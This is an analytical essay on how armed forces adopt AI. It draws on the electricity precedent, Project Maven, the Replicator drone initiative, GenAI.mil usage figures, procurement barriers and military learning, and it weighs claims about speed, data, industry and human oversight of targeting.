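| Communications | Carry images and orders despite jamming | Buys some equipment; a military satellite programme costs billions of dollars |
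| Fusion software | Combines the feeds into one picture | Steals the code, then adapts it to different sensors |
| Staff | Check results and choose targets | Recruits and trains them over years |
| Testing | Finds faults in the whole system | Repeats it with its own equipment |

The stolen model may work less well in its new setting. If its developers trained it on sharp pictures from expensive cameras, it may miss vehicles in the thief's grainier pictures. The thief can retrain it, but needs suitable pictures and people to label them. Combat data are especially hard to obtain. RUSI suggests that Chinese air-defence missiles may be less mature than Russian and American ones because China has less data from real engagements, even though its electronics are better than Russia's.

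Even a perfect stolen model adds little if the rest of the network is weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thief's sensors spot a vehicle 50 per cent of the time, its own model recognises 75 per cent of those, its communications deliver the position in time in 60 per cent of cases, and its weapons then hit 70 per cent of the time. If these chances are independent, multiplying them gives a success rate of about 16 per cent. A stolen model that recognises 95 per cent raises this to only about 20 per cent. With the same model, the original owner succeeds about 65 per cent of the time if its figures for the four stages are 90, 95, 90 and 85 per cent. Gilli and Gilli write that a network's performance depends on its weakest node. In this example the overall success rate is even lower than the weakest stage's, because every stage loses some targets.

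The Gillis had made a similar case about drones in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), which separates the difficulty of making a weapon from the difficulty of adopting it. In an extract published in The Diplomat, *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they write that one high-end drone, such as the American Reaper or Global Hawk, requires 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground. In the 2003 Iraq War, the Global Hawk flew 3 per cent of surveillance missions but helped to track and destroy 40 per cent of Iraqi tanks. It could do so only because satellites carried its pictures, command centres processed them and other aircraft attacked the targets. Learning to use drones well also takes time. Israel had used them since the 1970s, but the Gillis think it worked out how to exploit them fully only after its poor performance against Hezbollah in 2006.

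From this they wrongly concluded that "the use of drone strikes will not proliferate". In 2020 Azerbaijan fought with armed drones that it had bought from Turkey instead of designing its own, which is the kind of transfer Farley had in mind. Both sides in Ukraine have since used small attack drones in enormous numbers. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone sits within radio range of the target and needs no satellite or large command centre.

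Cheap drones also don't have to be nearly perfect. The Gillis note in The Diplomat that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, whereas an army can lose most of its $500 drones and still find them worth buying. The drones' motors, cameras and computer chips come largely from civilian markets, so a general manufacturing base is useful again, as it was when car makers began building aircraft in the First World War.

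## The electricity precedent for AI

Small attack drones already depend on parts from civilian markets. In *Engines of Power* (preprint 2021, revised journal version 2023), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, a governance researcher at the AI company DeepMind, argue that AI will tie armed forces to civilian industry in many more ways. Like Horowitz, they compare AI to electricity, but they also study how electricity affected armies and navies.

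### What sets a general-purpose technology apart

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it keeps improving for a long time, has many different uses and needs complementary changes elsewhere before it has its full effect. Ding and Dafoe give the screw as an example of a technology that doesn't qualify. Almost every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things together. Aircraft engines have improved greatly and have both civilian and military buyers, but they have few uses outside aviation. Electricity and computers meet all three conditions. The boundary is fuzzy, and some scholars would include aircraft.

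American factories show why the full benefit takes so long. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one central engine through shafts and belts, and just replacing that engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Electric motors rose from just under 5 per cent of installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 to 55 per cent in 1919, but productivity surged only in the 1920s. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, cites the economic historian Paul David's finding that factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around the dynamo, an electric generator dating from the 1870s.

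Ding and Dafoe expect a similar pattern in armed forces. A general-purpose technology improves many military activities, often in ways that nobody foresees. It also raises industrial output, which lets a country make more weapons. The largest effects arrive late, because forces first have to retrain people and change how they work.

They also propose the industrial dependency hypothesis, that a general-purpose technology gives an advantage to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. Civilians have far more uses for such a technology than soldiers do, so most of the money, engineers and technical standards are outside the armed forces. Shortly before the First World War, civilian employers paid skilled electricians around $100 a month, while the US Army offered its electrician-sergeants only about $40. The army used direct current in its coastal forts until the expense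 of running separate power systems pushed it towards the alternating current that commercial utilities used.

A single armed service may also spend too little on the technology. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), Ding and Dafoe class electricity between 1890 and 1920 as infrastructure whose benefits spread well beyond whoever pays for it. A navy that trains electricians, for example, loses part of its investment whenever one leaves for a civilian job.

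Horowitz's two requirements, money and organisational capital, help explain who adopts a particular innovation. Ding and Dafoe accept this, but argue that a strong civilian industry in a technology helps a force with every innovation that uses it. They therefore doubt that commercial AI will equalise military power, and they expect a broad supply of AI engineers to matter more than a few star researchers. Ding makes the same argument about whole economies in an interview, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), where he says the leaders of past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread new technologies throughout their economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the most advanced inventions.

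### How armies and navies took up electricity

Many people in the late nineteenth century expected electricity to produce a decisive weapon, such as a ray that could destroy an army. In 1911 an American magazine imagined that by 1950 electrical forces would have made guns and explosives obsolete. Yet even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

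The military uses of electricity that mattered were less dramatic. In the war of 1870–71, the French used searchlights to reveal Prussian troops around Paris at night. Navies later used electricity to move and fire guns, measure ranges and pass orders around a ship. In the First World War, British listeners tracked German submarines by their radio signals.

Radio spread slowly. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the Royal Navy fitted its fleet with wireless telegraphy in 1900. By 1914, Britain had what Ding and Dafoe describe as a "patchy global network" for naval radio. Radio took longer to spread to aircraft because the sets they carried at the end of the First World War worked badly. Germany did not equip its air force with a complete set of radio equipment until 1938.

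The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but needed about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Before radio, a captain at sea was largely beyond the reach of his superiors. Radio let officials on land give him orders, and senior officers resisted it because they saw it as a threat to their authority. It took the First World War, several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson to complete the change.

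Gunnery changed at a similar pace. The Royal Navy introduced electric firing in the early 1870s. By 1914, about half the British battlefleet had director firing, in which one officer aims and fires all of a ship's heavy guns together from a central position. Ding and Dafoe treat the whole period as a single delay, which somewhat exaggerates how slow adoption was, because firing one gun electrically is much simpler than controlling all of them together. More oddly, they date the widespread adoption of electric firing on land to the 1960s, when American forces in Vietnam used electrically powered machine guns. Field telephones, which armies used heavily in the First World War, would be a better sign of when armies took up electricity.

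Electricity's effect on arms production is the hardest to measure. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was making them at a rate of 30,000 a year by the end of the First World War. Electric power helped, but so did wartime spending and a huge new workforce. Ding and Dafoe date the surge in American productivity to after that war, so it is more likely to have contributed to arms production in the Second World War, when the United States built more than 250,000 aircraft. Economic historians also disagree about how much electrification raised productivity. Ding and Dafoe cite one study of five industrial countries that questions the benefit and later research using patents that supports it.

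### Russia's radios and submarines

Ding and Dafoe test the industrial dependency hypothesis by comparing Britain with Russia. Russia was a great power whose armed forces were sometimes ahead in electrical technology. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from its naval mine school. In 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, Russian forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. The Russian military also paid for research, trained scientists and subsidised electrical companies.

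But the civilian industry behind these efforts was weak. Russia had no leading electrical company of its own and relied on foreign suppliers for high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments. When the First World War cut off imports, Russian factories could not make replacements, even with government help. Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

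Russia's weakness in military communications showed at the Battle of Tannenberg in August 1914. One of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a few manual Morse machines. Its signallers also lacked the training to encrypt messages properly, so German commanders learned the Russians' marching orders. Russia lost the battle, and the Germans took about 100,000 prisoners. Ding and Dafoe cite an American signals officer and a military historian who blame the defeat largely on the lack of communications.

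Russia was also poorer than Britain and had a different military culture, which might have held back any new technology. To check this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which were new and disruptive in the same period but had far fewer uses than electricity. If poverty or military culture had been the problem, Russia should have been just as far behind in submarines as in electricity.

Ding and Dafoe find that Russia was closer to Britain in submarines. The journal version counts 18 Russian submarines before the war and rates the newest classes, the Morzh and the Bars, as equal to the best foreign boats. In the Baltic, the Bars class sank eight merchant vessels in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 during the war. Russian submarines sank or captured 25 ships in the Black Sea. In 1912, Russia launched the Krab, the first submarine designed to lay mines. Ding and Dafoe conclude that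 a small group of specialists could master the submarine, whereas electrification needed skilled people throughout the armed forces.

### How much the comparison can bear

The submarine figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Britain sank ships in the Baltic with fewer than a dozen submarines, from a navy that had more than 70 in 1914, and sinkings depend heavily on how many targets pass by. Russia's Bars class entered service only from 1915, so it can't have been part of the country's pre-war strength. Russia was probably less far behind in submarines than in radio, but nobody can measure the two gaps on the same scale.

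Submarines also used electricity, since they ran on batteries and electric motors under water. The preprint describes them as one of electricity's applications. This overlap makes the contrast between a narrow technology and a general one less clear. According to a note in the journal version, one of the main shortcomings of Russian submarines was their dependence on German diesel-electric engines, which Russia lost access to when the war began. That dependence supports the idea that a weak civilian industry limits what a force can do, since the same shortage affected both technologies.

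The electrical industries of Britain and Russia differed so much in strength that comparing the two countries is an easy test of the hypothesis. Comparing countries with strong electrical industries is a harder test, and the results are mixed. The United States had one of the largest electrical industries in the world, yet its navy took about fifteen years to absorb radio because officers objected to it. That delay is easier to explain by organisational capital than by industry. Germany's electrical companies were also among the world's best, but in September 1914 German headquarters struggled to stay in radio contact with its armies at the Marne.

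Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case and describe their article as a building block for further research. Their best evidence is what happened to Russian supplies after 1914, because it shows how a weak industry harmed the military. The case supports the conclusion that a force without a civilian industry behind it will struggle to electrify. It does not show that having such an industry is enough, or that industry matters more than officers' willingness to change.

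### Whether AI needs as much rebuilding

AI fits the definition of a general-purpose technology well. It has improved quickly for more than a decade, and armed forces already use it to recognise images, guide drones and draft reports. The comparison with electricity is weaker for physical equipment. Electrification required power stations, cables, motors and new factory layouts, whereas anyone who already has a computer and a network connection can use a language model.

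In December 2025, the American defence department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial language models. At the end of August 2026 it added ChatGPT and Grok, making them available to 3 million military and civilian workers, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Software can reach that many users in a day, which would have been impossible for a navy installing radios.

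AI needs a great deal of equipment, but much of it is in data centres that civilian companies build. Computing power is already in short supply. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that "we don't have the capacity", referring to the whole industry as well as his own department (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). This fits the industrial dependency hypothesis, since a force whose country has few data centres must rent computing power abroad or make do with less.

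How much a force has to rebuild also varies with the system. A targeting network needs sensors and secure communications as well as a model. An army can put better guidance into its next batch of small drones within months, because it uses them up quickly. A navy may keep a warship for thirty years or more, and changing its sensors and wiring means taking it out of service. Factory owners had a similar reason to delay switching to electricity, since a working steam engine was expensive to throw away.

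AI can also help with its own adoption. An AI model can write the code that connects an old database to a new one, or teach a clerk to use a program, whereas a dynamo could not design the factory around it. If AI does much of this complementary work, the delay should be shorter than it was for electricity.

### Whether the delay will last for decades

Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timeline, its long gestation period could last until around the 2050s. They count from the early 2010s, when there were breakthroughs in deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. But counting from 2012, their own evidence gives very different dates depending on which part of electricity's history is used for comparison.

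| Delay in the electricity case | Length | Same delay for AI, from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy integrates radio, 1899 to about 1914 | 15 years | 2027 |
| From Hertz's demonstration to patchy British naval coverage, 1888–1914 | 26 years | 2038 |
| From the main inventions to higher American factory productivity, 1880s–1920s | 40 years | 2052 |
| From the dynamo to widespread military use, 1871 to the Second World War | About 70 years | Early 2080s |

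The dates also depend on the starting point. The US Navy's fifteen years are counted from when it could have had working radios. For language models, the nearest equivalent is the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and counting from then would move the first date in the table from 2027 to 2037. Ding and Dafoe also mention evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time than the last to raise productivity. The precedent therefore gives good reason to expect some delay but very little idea of how long it will be.

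AI itself is advancing far faster than electricity did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. In its original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that the abilities useful for AI research were still improving rapidly (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

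Progress is slower where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Military work includes both kinds of task: a programmer can quickly find out whether two systems exchange data correctly, but a general may not learn whether a new way of organising a brigade works until there is a war.

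Figures on AI use are harder to interpret than figures on capability. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, cites a 2024 estimate that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown since, but the estimate shows how far a count of users can overstate how much work has changed.

The Pentagon's counts of GenAI.mil users do not agree. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million daily users in June, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, put the total at almost 1.7 million in July. In September, a senior official said at the conference Harper covered that 1.7 million people had used the platform and about half a million used it nearly every day. That week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than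 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another official. Weekly users cannot exceed total users, so the officials must have been counting different things. The most informative figure is the half million near-daily users, about a sixth of the workforce nine months after the launch.

That is still remarkably fast compared with naval radio. Delays are also shorter than in American weapons programmes, which are often years late. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the platform in early July, as Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*. It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. It was therefore about eight weeks late.

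Much of the use is office work, though. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gives one example. By April 2026, staff had also used the platform to create 100,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Language models have therefore reached the third step, fielded, on the scale from announcement to changed force, but mainly for administration. As with Central Command's use of Claude, there is no evidence yet that units have reorganised around the software.

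Scholars who expect a long delay for AI point to this kind of reorganisation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, because new methods must first become products and organisations must then change to use them. *Lab vs. Life*, a post on the Second Thoughts blog, contrasts their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence emerges from a research laboratory in relative isolation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will determine the pace of transformation.

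The argument from electricity is about society as a whole, and armed forces differ from it in ways that could speed up or slow down adoption. A commander can order a unit to use new software, and an army at war has urgent reasons to do so. But an army at peace, unlike a business, does not risk losing customers if it fails to change.

The US Navy's experience with radio suggests that AI will meet the most resistance where it takes authority away from commanders. Software that lets a distant headquarters choose targets for a ship's captain or a brigade commander could take much longer to become routine than a program that drafts reports for Congress, even if it works just as well.

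## Money, skilled people and procurement

The United States spends more on its armed forces than any other country, but spending alone does not determine how quickly they adopt military AI. American forces have been fast to adopt targeting software and much slower to adopt cheap autonomous drones. Both require money, technical staff, usable data, and factories and computing power, but in different proportions, and a large budget buys some of these much more easily than others.

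### Four resources

Money is the most plentiful of the resources needed to adopt military AI. Steckler puts American defence appropriations for 2026 at about $1 trillion, the highest on record, and President Trump has requested $1.5 trillion for 2027. But Congress approves money for particular purposes, so officials cannot freely move it to whatever works. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, needed room to experiment, but a House committee demanded a line-by-line account of his funding request. For more than a decade, Congress has also stopped the air force from retiring its Global Hawk drones and spending the savings on a successor better able to survive jamming.

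Technical staff are scarcer. The defence department lost about 8 per cent of its civilian workforce in 2025. The army has created a career path for AI officers, but Steckler expects its graduate-level entry requirements to keep their numbers too low. Soldiers in an existing army programme for AI scholars have had worse promotion prospects than the army at large, which gives ambitious officers a good reason to stay away. Congress can fund higher salaries, but that would not directly improve these prospects because the army decides whom to promote.

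Armed forces also need usable data, and they can collect a great deal that no model can learn from. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, a US Army AI programme, said its data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 nevertheless counts two decades of operational data among America's main advantages. The same week, defence secretary Pete Hegseth complained that too much of it was "stranded" in separate databases (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Much of the operational data also comes from wars against insurgents and would be less useful against Chinese ships and aircraft.

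The United States is short of factories for small drones. Chinese models make up 90 per cent of its commercial drone market, and American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. One manufacturer told Steckler that avoiding Chinese components makes building drones 100 times more expensive. That may be an exaggeration, but American wages alone are roughly ten times higher than in Ukraine.

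Much of America's computing power is unsuitable for secret work. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, as saying that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. This qualifies Ding and Dafoe's industrial dependency hypothesis, since a force backed by a huge civilian industry may still be unable to use much of that industry's equipment. The Pentagon has asked Congress for $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", and in September 2026 Mazol was still seeking money for government-owned data centres.

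### Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017, when American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Its stated purpose was to sort the footage with image recognition. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that the project's director, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, intended from the outset to use it for targeting as well. Cukor thought it would take twenty years to remake the American military around AI.

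Project Maven's first years went badly. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. In 2022 the Pentagon divided the project between its AI office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images. That October an official blamed Congress for holding up the transfer (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

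It took the Pentagon until May 2024 to sign a five-year, $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of the project. The contract initially covered five commands. A year later, officials raised its limit by $795 million because they expected many more users, according to DefenseScoop (2025). In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, with its own stable funding, by the end of September. An analyst quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) thought the deadline was aggressive, but said Maven was growing because people liked it.

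By then every combatant command was using the Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that a broader licence for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October.

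*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how users plan and order a strike with the software. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map. An image-recognition model draws a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst checks the label. The software then lists the aircraft or other weapons that could reach the target and compares them by distance, time and fuel. A user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result. Staff used to move each detection by hand through eight or nine separate systems. Cukor said that analysts had spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

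The language model, which Palantir added later, lets staff question the system in ordinary English and can look for patterns in thousands of detections. The Pentagon relied on a single supplier, Anthropic, for the model and has since fallen out with the company. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he could not easily switch on other models because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work.

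Maven suited American strengths. It used drones and satellites that the United States already owned and that supplied plenty of pictures. Once the software worked, the military could add users without building a new factory, though each user needed an account, training and a secure connection.

### What the target figures measure

An unnamed official at the geospatial agency gave Manson the best-known figures on Maven's effect. The United States had been able to hit fewer than 100 targets a day. Image recognition raised the number to 1,000, and adding a language model raised it to 5,000. Steckler describes the same figures as targets processed. On this more cautious reading, they measure how many targets a staff can prepare for attack in a day.

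The number of strikes is far below the supposed maximum of 5,000 a day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, which is about 340 a day, or 7 per cent of that maximum. Even the first day's total, which passed 1,000, was well short of it. Aircraft, munitions or the supply of worthwhile targets must have set the limit, so raising processing capacity from 1,000 to 5,000 probably made little difference on an average day. Manson herself says in an interview with Tech Policy Press that the high strike totals need not be due to AI.

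The starting figure of "under a hundred" targets a day also probably understates what American forces could once hit. By the US Air Force's count, coalition aircraft released more than 29,000 munitions in about a month during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 14 years before Maven existed. Even with several munitions per target, that is well over 100 targets a day. Planners had chosen many of those targets long in advance, so the figure may cover only targets that staff find and process during the fighting.

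Exercises by the army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024 provide better evidence. CSIS quotes an assessment that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. A headquarters that needs a hundredth of the people for a job has changed how it works, so this is some evidence that one corps has begun to take the fourth step, from fielding a system to changing the organisation around it, though only in exercises.

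None of these numbers measures whether the targets were the right ones. Steckler compares them with American commanders' counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam, and judges that faster strikes on Iran have not brought strategic success.

### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, launched the Replicator initiative to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Belfer Center describes a second aim, to establish a procurement process that the Pentagon could repeat. By the deadline in August 2025, troops had received hundreds of systems, according to current and former officials cited by DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025).

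Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, reports that Replicator's former director defended the initiative by pointing to thousands more drones on contract. But the stated goal was to put drones in the hands of troops, which signing a contract does not achieve. Supporters also say that the initiative changed how the Pentagon buys, a claim that is harder to check.

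Most of the delivered drones were Switchblades, small flying munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Even at that price, the United States could easily have afforded the drones it failed to field, since 3,000 Switchblades would have cost about $300 million, or 0.03 per cent of a $1 trillion budget.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. Hicks gave the initiative no budget of its own and used money that already belonged to the army, navy and other services. She expected this to be faster because it avoided creating "new bureaucracy". But the services insisted on using their existing contracts, which were slower and less flexible. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and some of its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to judge them. After the committee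 chose the Switchblade, one office managed the aircraft and another managed its munition, so no single office was responsible for delivering a complete weapon.

The causes went beyond the Pentagon's paperwork. American factories could not produce drones in large numbers, and Responsible Statecraft cites reports of technical glitches and trouble integrating the systems. Units also received them without new doctrine or guidance on how to use them.

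Maven looks more successful than Replicator partly because it had more time. Two years after Maven's launch, Google had left the project and the first large contract for the Smart System was still five years away. Maven would also have looked like a failure if it had faced Replicator's deadline.

The United States sometimes fields new hardware quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 to make LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later. The design was simple and already proven in war, and one firm was responsible for it.

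### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler, a former army aviation officer, identifies eight barriers to military AI, using autonomous drones as his example. He mainly discusses which barriers a major war would remove, but his evidence also shows where money would help.

| Barrier | Example | What more money could do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions | Speed up research, though the hardest problems may remain |
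| Cultural inertia | The army persisted for a decade with an unsuccessful pairing of drones and helicopters | Very little |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared responsibility for the Switchblade | Little, and it may encourage hasty buying |
| Political obstacles | Members of Congress defended a troubled class of warship to protect jobs | Little |
| Industrial challenges | Drone makers rely on Chinese batteries and minerals | Build capacity, but over years |
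| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew a year after its contract but needed six more years to be cleared for operations | Pay for more testers and test ranges |
| Integration | American drone courses last from two days to three weeks, while Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months | Pay for training and networks, but not for trust |
| Oversight | In Afghanistan, armed aircraft sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Very little |

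Money does not completely remove any of these barriers. It helps most with testing, training and industry, where the Pentagon can buy more of what it already knows how to use, and least where someone has to give up authority, a familiar job or a factory in their district. This broadly supports Horowitz's claim that surplus money cannot quickly make up for a shortage of organisational capital.

### The case for keeping testing and oversight

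Steckler wants the Pentagon to keep testing and oversight but modernise them, partly because troops avoid equipment they do not trust. In 2024, during the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Haste can also put useless or dangerous equipment into the field. The M-16 rifle, rushed to marines in Vietnam, failed often, and limited early testing left the Switchblade unprepared for jamming in Ukraine. Yet in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts to its testing office of nearly 74 per cent in staff and 80 per cent in budget.

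How much testing is worthwhile depends on the system. Ukraine approves some uncrewed systems in as little as two weeks, because a unit can stop using a cheap drone that fails. Steckler thinks an aircraft meant to carry out complex operations on its own needs far more scrutiny. He would let machines act alone against a missile heading for a city, but wants people to weigh the risk to civilians in an attack. He fears that handing such decisions to machines would make leaders readier to use force. He also wants clear accountability when a strike goes wrong, and notes that an air strike that killed more than 175 children and teachers at a school in Minab, Iran, is under formal investigation.

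Cukor, by contrast, pushed minimally tested software into real wars because he believed that only use in combat would improve it and teach troops to trust it. His argument is strongest for a system like early Maven, where an analyst could look at the same picture and reject a wrong label.

Human oversight weakens as the number of targets grows. If a cell of 20 people handled 5,000 targets a day, each person would have to check 250. In a twelve-hour shift, that leaves less than three minutes per target, even if they do nothing else, so their oversight could easily become a formality.

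### The 2026 strategy and its results

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises for defence contractors. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the defence department) says in its AI strategy (2026) that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) warns that this kind of competitive pressure can make an institution less patient with thorough evaluation.

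The strategy sets up seven projects, from drone swarms to office software, each with one accountable leader and a demonstration due within six months. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law. Every service chief and combatant commander must appoint someone to develop AI and fighting methods together. These measures address several causes of Replicator's problems, especially its divided responsibility.

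The order on data gives each part of the department 30 days to hand over a catalogue of its data, though a memorandum of May 2021 had already required such catalogues. The new order adds that anyone who refuses a request from the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. In September 2026 Stanley said that the department was good at using data for tactical purposes but not at connecting its supply chains, from early manufacturing to the front. Supply-chain data are spread among many companies and offices, whereas Maven's pictures come largely from the military's own sensors.

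The most visible result is the rollout of chatbots on GenAI.mil. Mazol said that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when Trump returned to office in January 2025, compared with the half million who now use the platform nearly every day.

The strategy calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, but new models have arrived more slowly. On 12 January Hegseth said that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join the platform that month, and OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced ChatGPT's addition on 9 February. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both went live on 31 August. Connecting a new supplier is harder than updating an existing supplier's models, so later models may arrive faster.

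The strategy also ties future funding to how much people use each system and how much it helps their work. Use is far easier to count than improvement, so a manager whose budget depends on these measures has a reason to increase the number of users, whether or not the work improves.

The US reforms to military procurement date from 2025. The Pentagon replaced its programme offices with portfolio executives, each in charge of an entire area of capability, so that one office could manage both an aircraft and its munitions. It also abolished JCIDS, its slow formal process for deciding what the forces need. Congress included parts of two reform bills in the defence authorisation act for 2026.

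Steckler sees drawbacks in these changes. JCIDS was slow, but companies knew from it what to build. Without minimum standards, the services may buy systems that cannot work together. A single office does not guarantee success either. The F-35 fighter programme has been run by one since 2001 and still had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth. Earlier reforms have a poor record, and a 2011 army study of the efforts since 1960 called success "an elusive goal".

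It is too early to judge the new system by its products. LUCAS came through a programme that dates from 2022, so these reforms cannot explain its speed. In early December, officials were still planning one part of the reorganisation, the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The public may also learn less about results. After the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, experts urged it to share as much information as it used to (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

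Progress since Replicator is easiest to measure in small drones. The Drone Dominance programme, which has a budget of more than $1 billion, makes companies compete in practical trials. A Ukrainian drone maker and its British partner won the first round by more than ten points. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that, after the second round, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. That is many times what Replicator delivered, but Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day and would use them up in a week.

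## How armed forces learn, in war and in peace

An army that relies on drones, as Ukraine's does, has to keep learning as well as buying, because the enemy finds ways to stop each model. In the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), Treston Wheat and David Kirichenko write that a new drone design stayed effective for about seven months early in the war, three or four months by 2024, and often only four to six weeks by early 2025.

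### The learning loop

An armed force has learned something when experience changes how it works and the change remains after the people who had the experience have left. Learning is a loop of five steps. Someone notices a problem and tries a remedy. The force then judges whether the remedy worked, spreads it to other units and retains it. The enemy responds, and the loop starts again.

NATO states have set up permanent offices since the early 2000s to help their armed forces learn. Dyson, in *The Military as a Learning Organisation*, describes the official procedure. A soldier reports an observation, and analysts look for the cause, propose a fix and name the body that should carry it out. At that point NATO calls the result only a "lesson identified".

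Learning can fail at any step. A force may not notice a problem because its recent enemies never caused it. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements set in the early 2010s, when opponents in Iraq and Afghanistan did little jamming. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers cut its link, a problem Skydio says it had warned about.

Armed forces need permission to try new solutions to their problems. Kenda (2005), in *Lessons Learned From the Use of the Machine Gun*, recounts that James Ripley, the Union army's chief of ordnance, urged the government in 1861 to refuse all offers of new and untried weapons. His motive was reasonable, because mixed calibres made ammunition hard to supply, but his policy also kept out the first machine guns.

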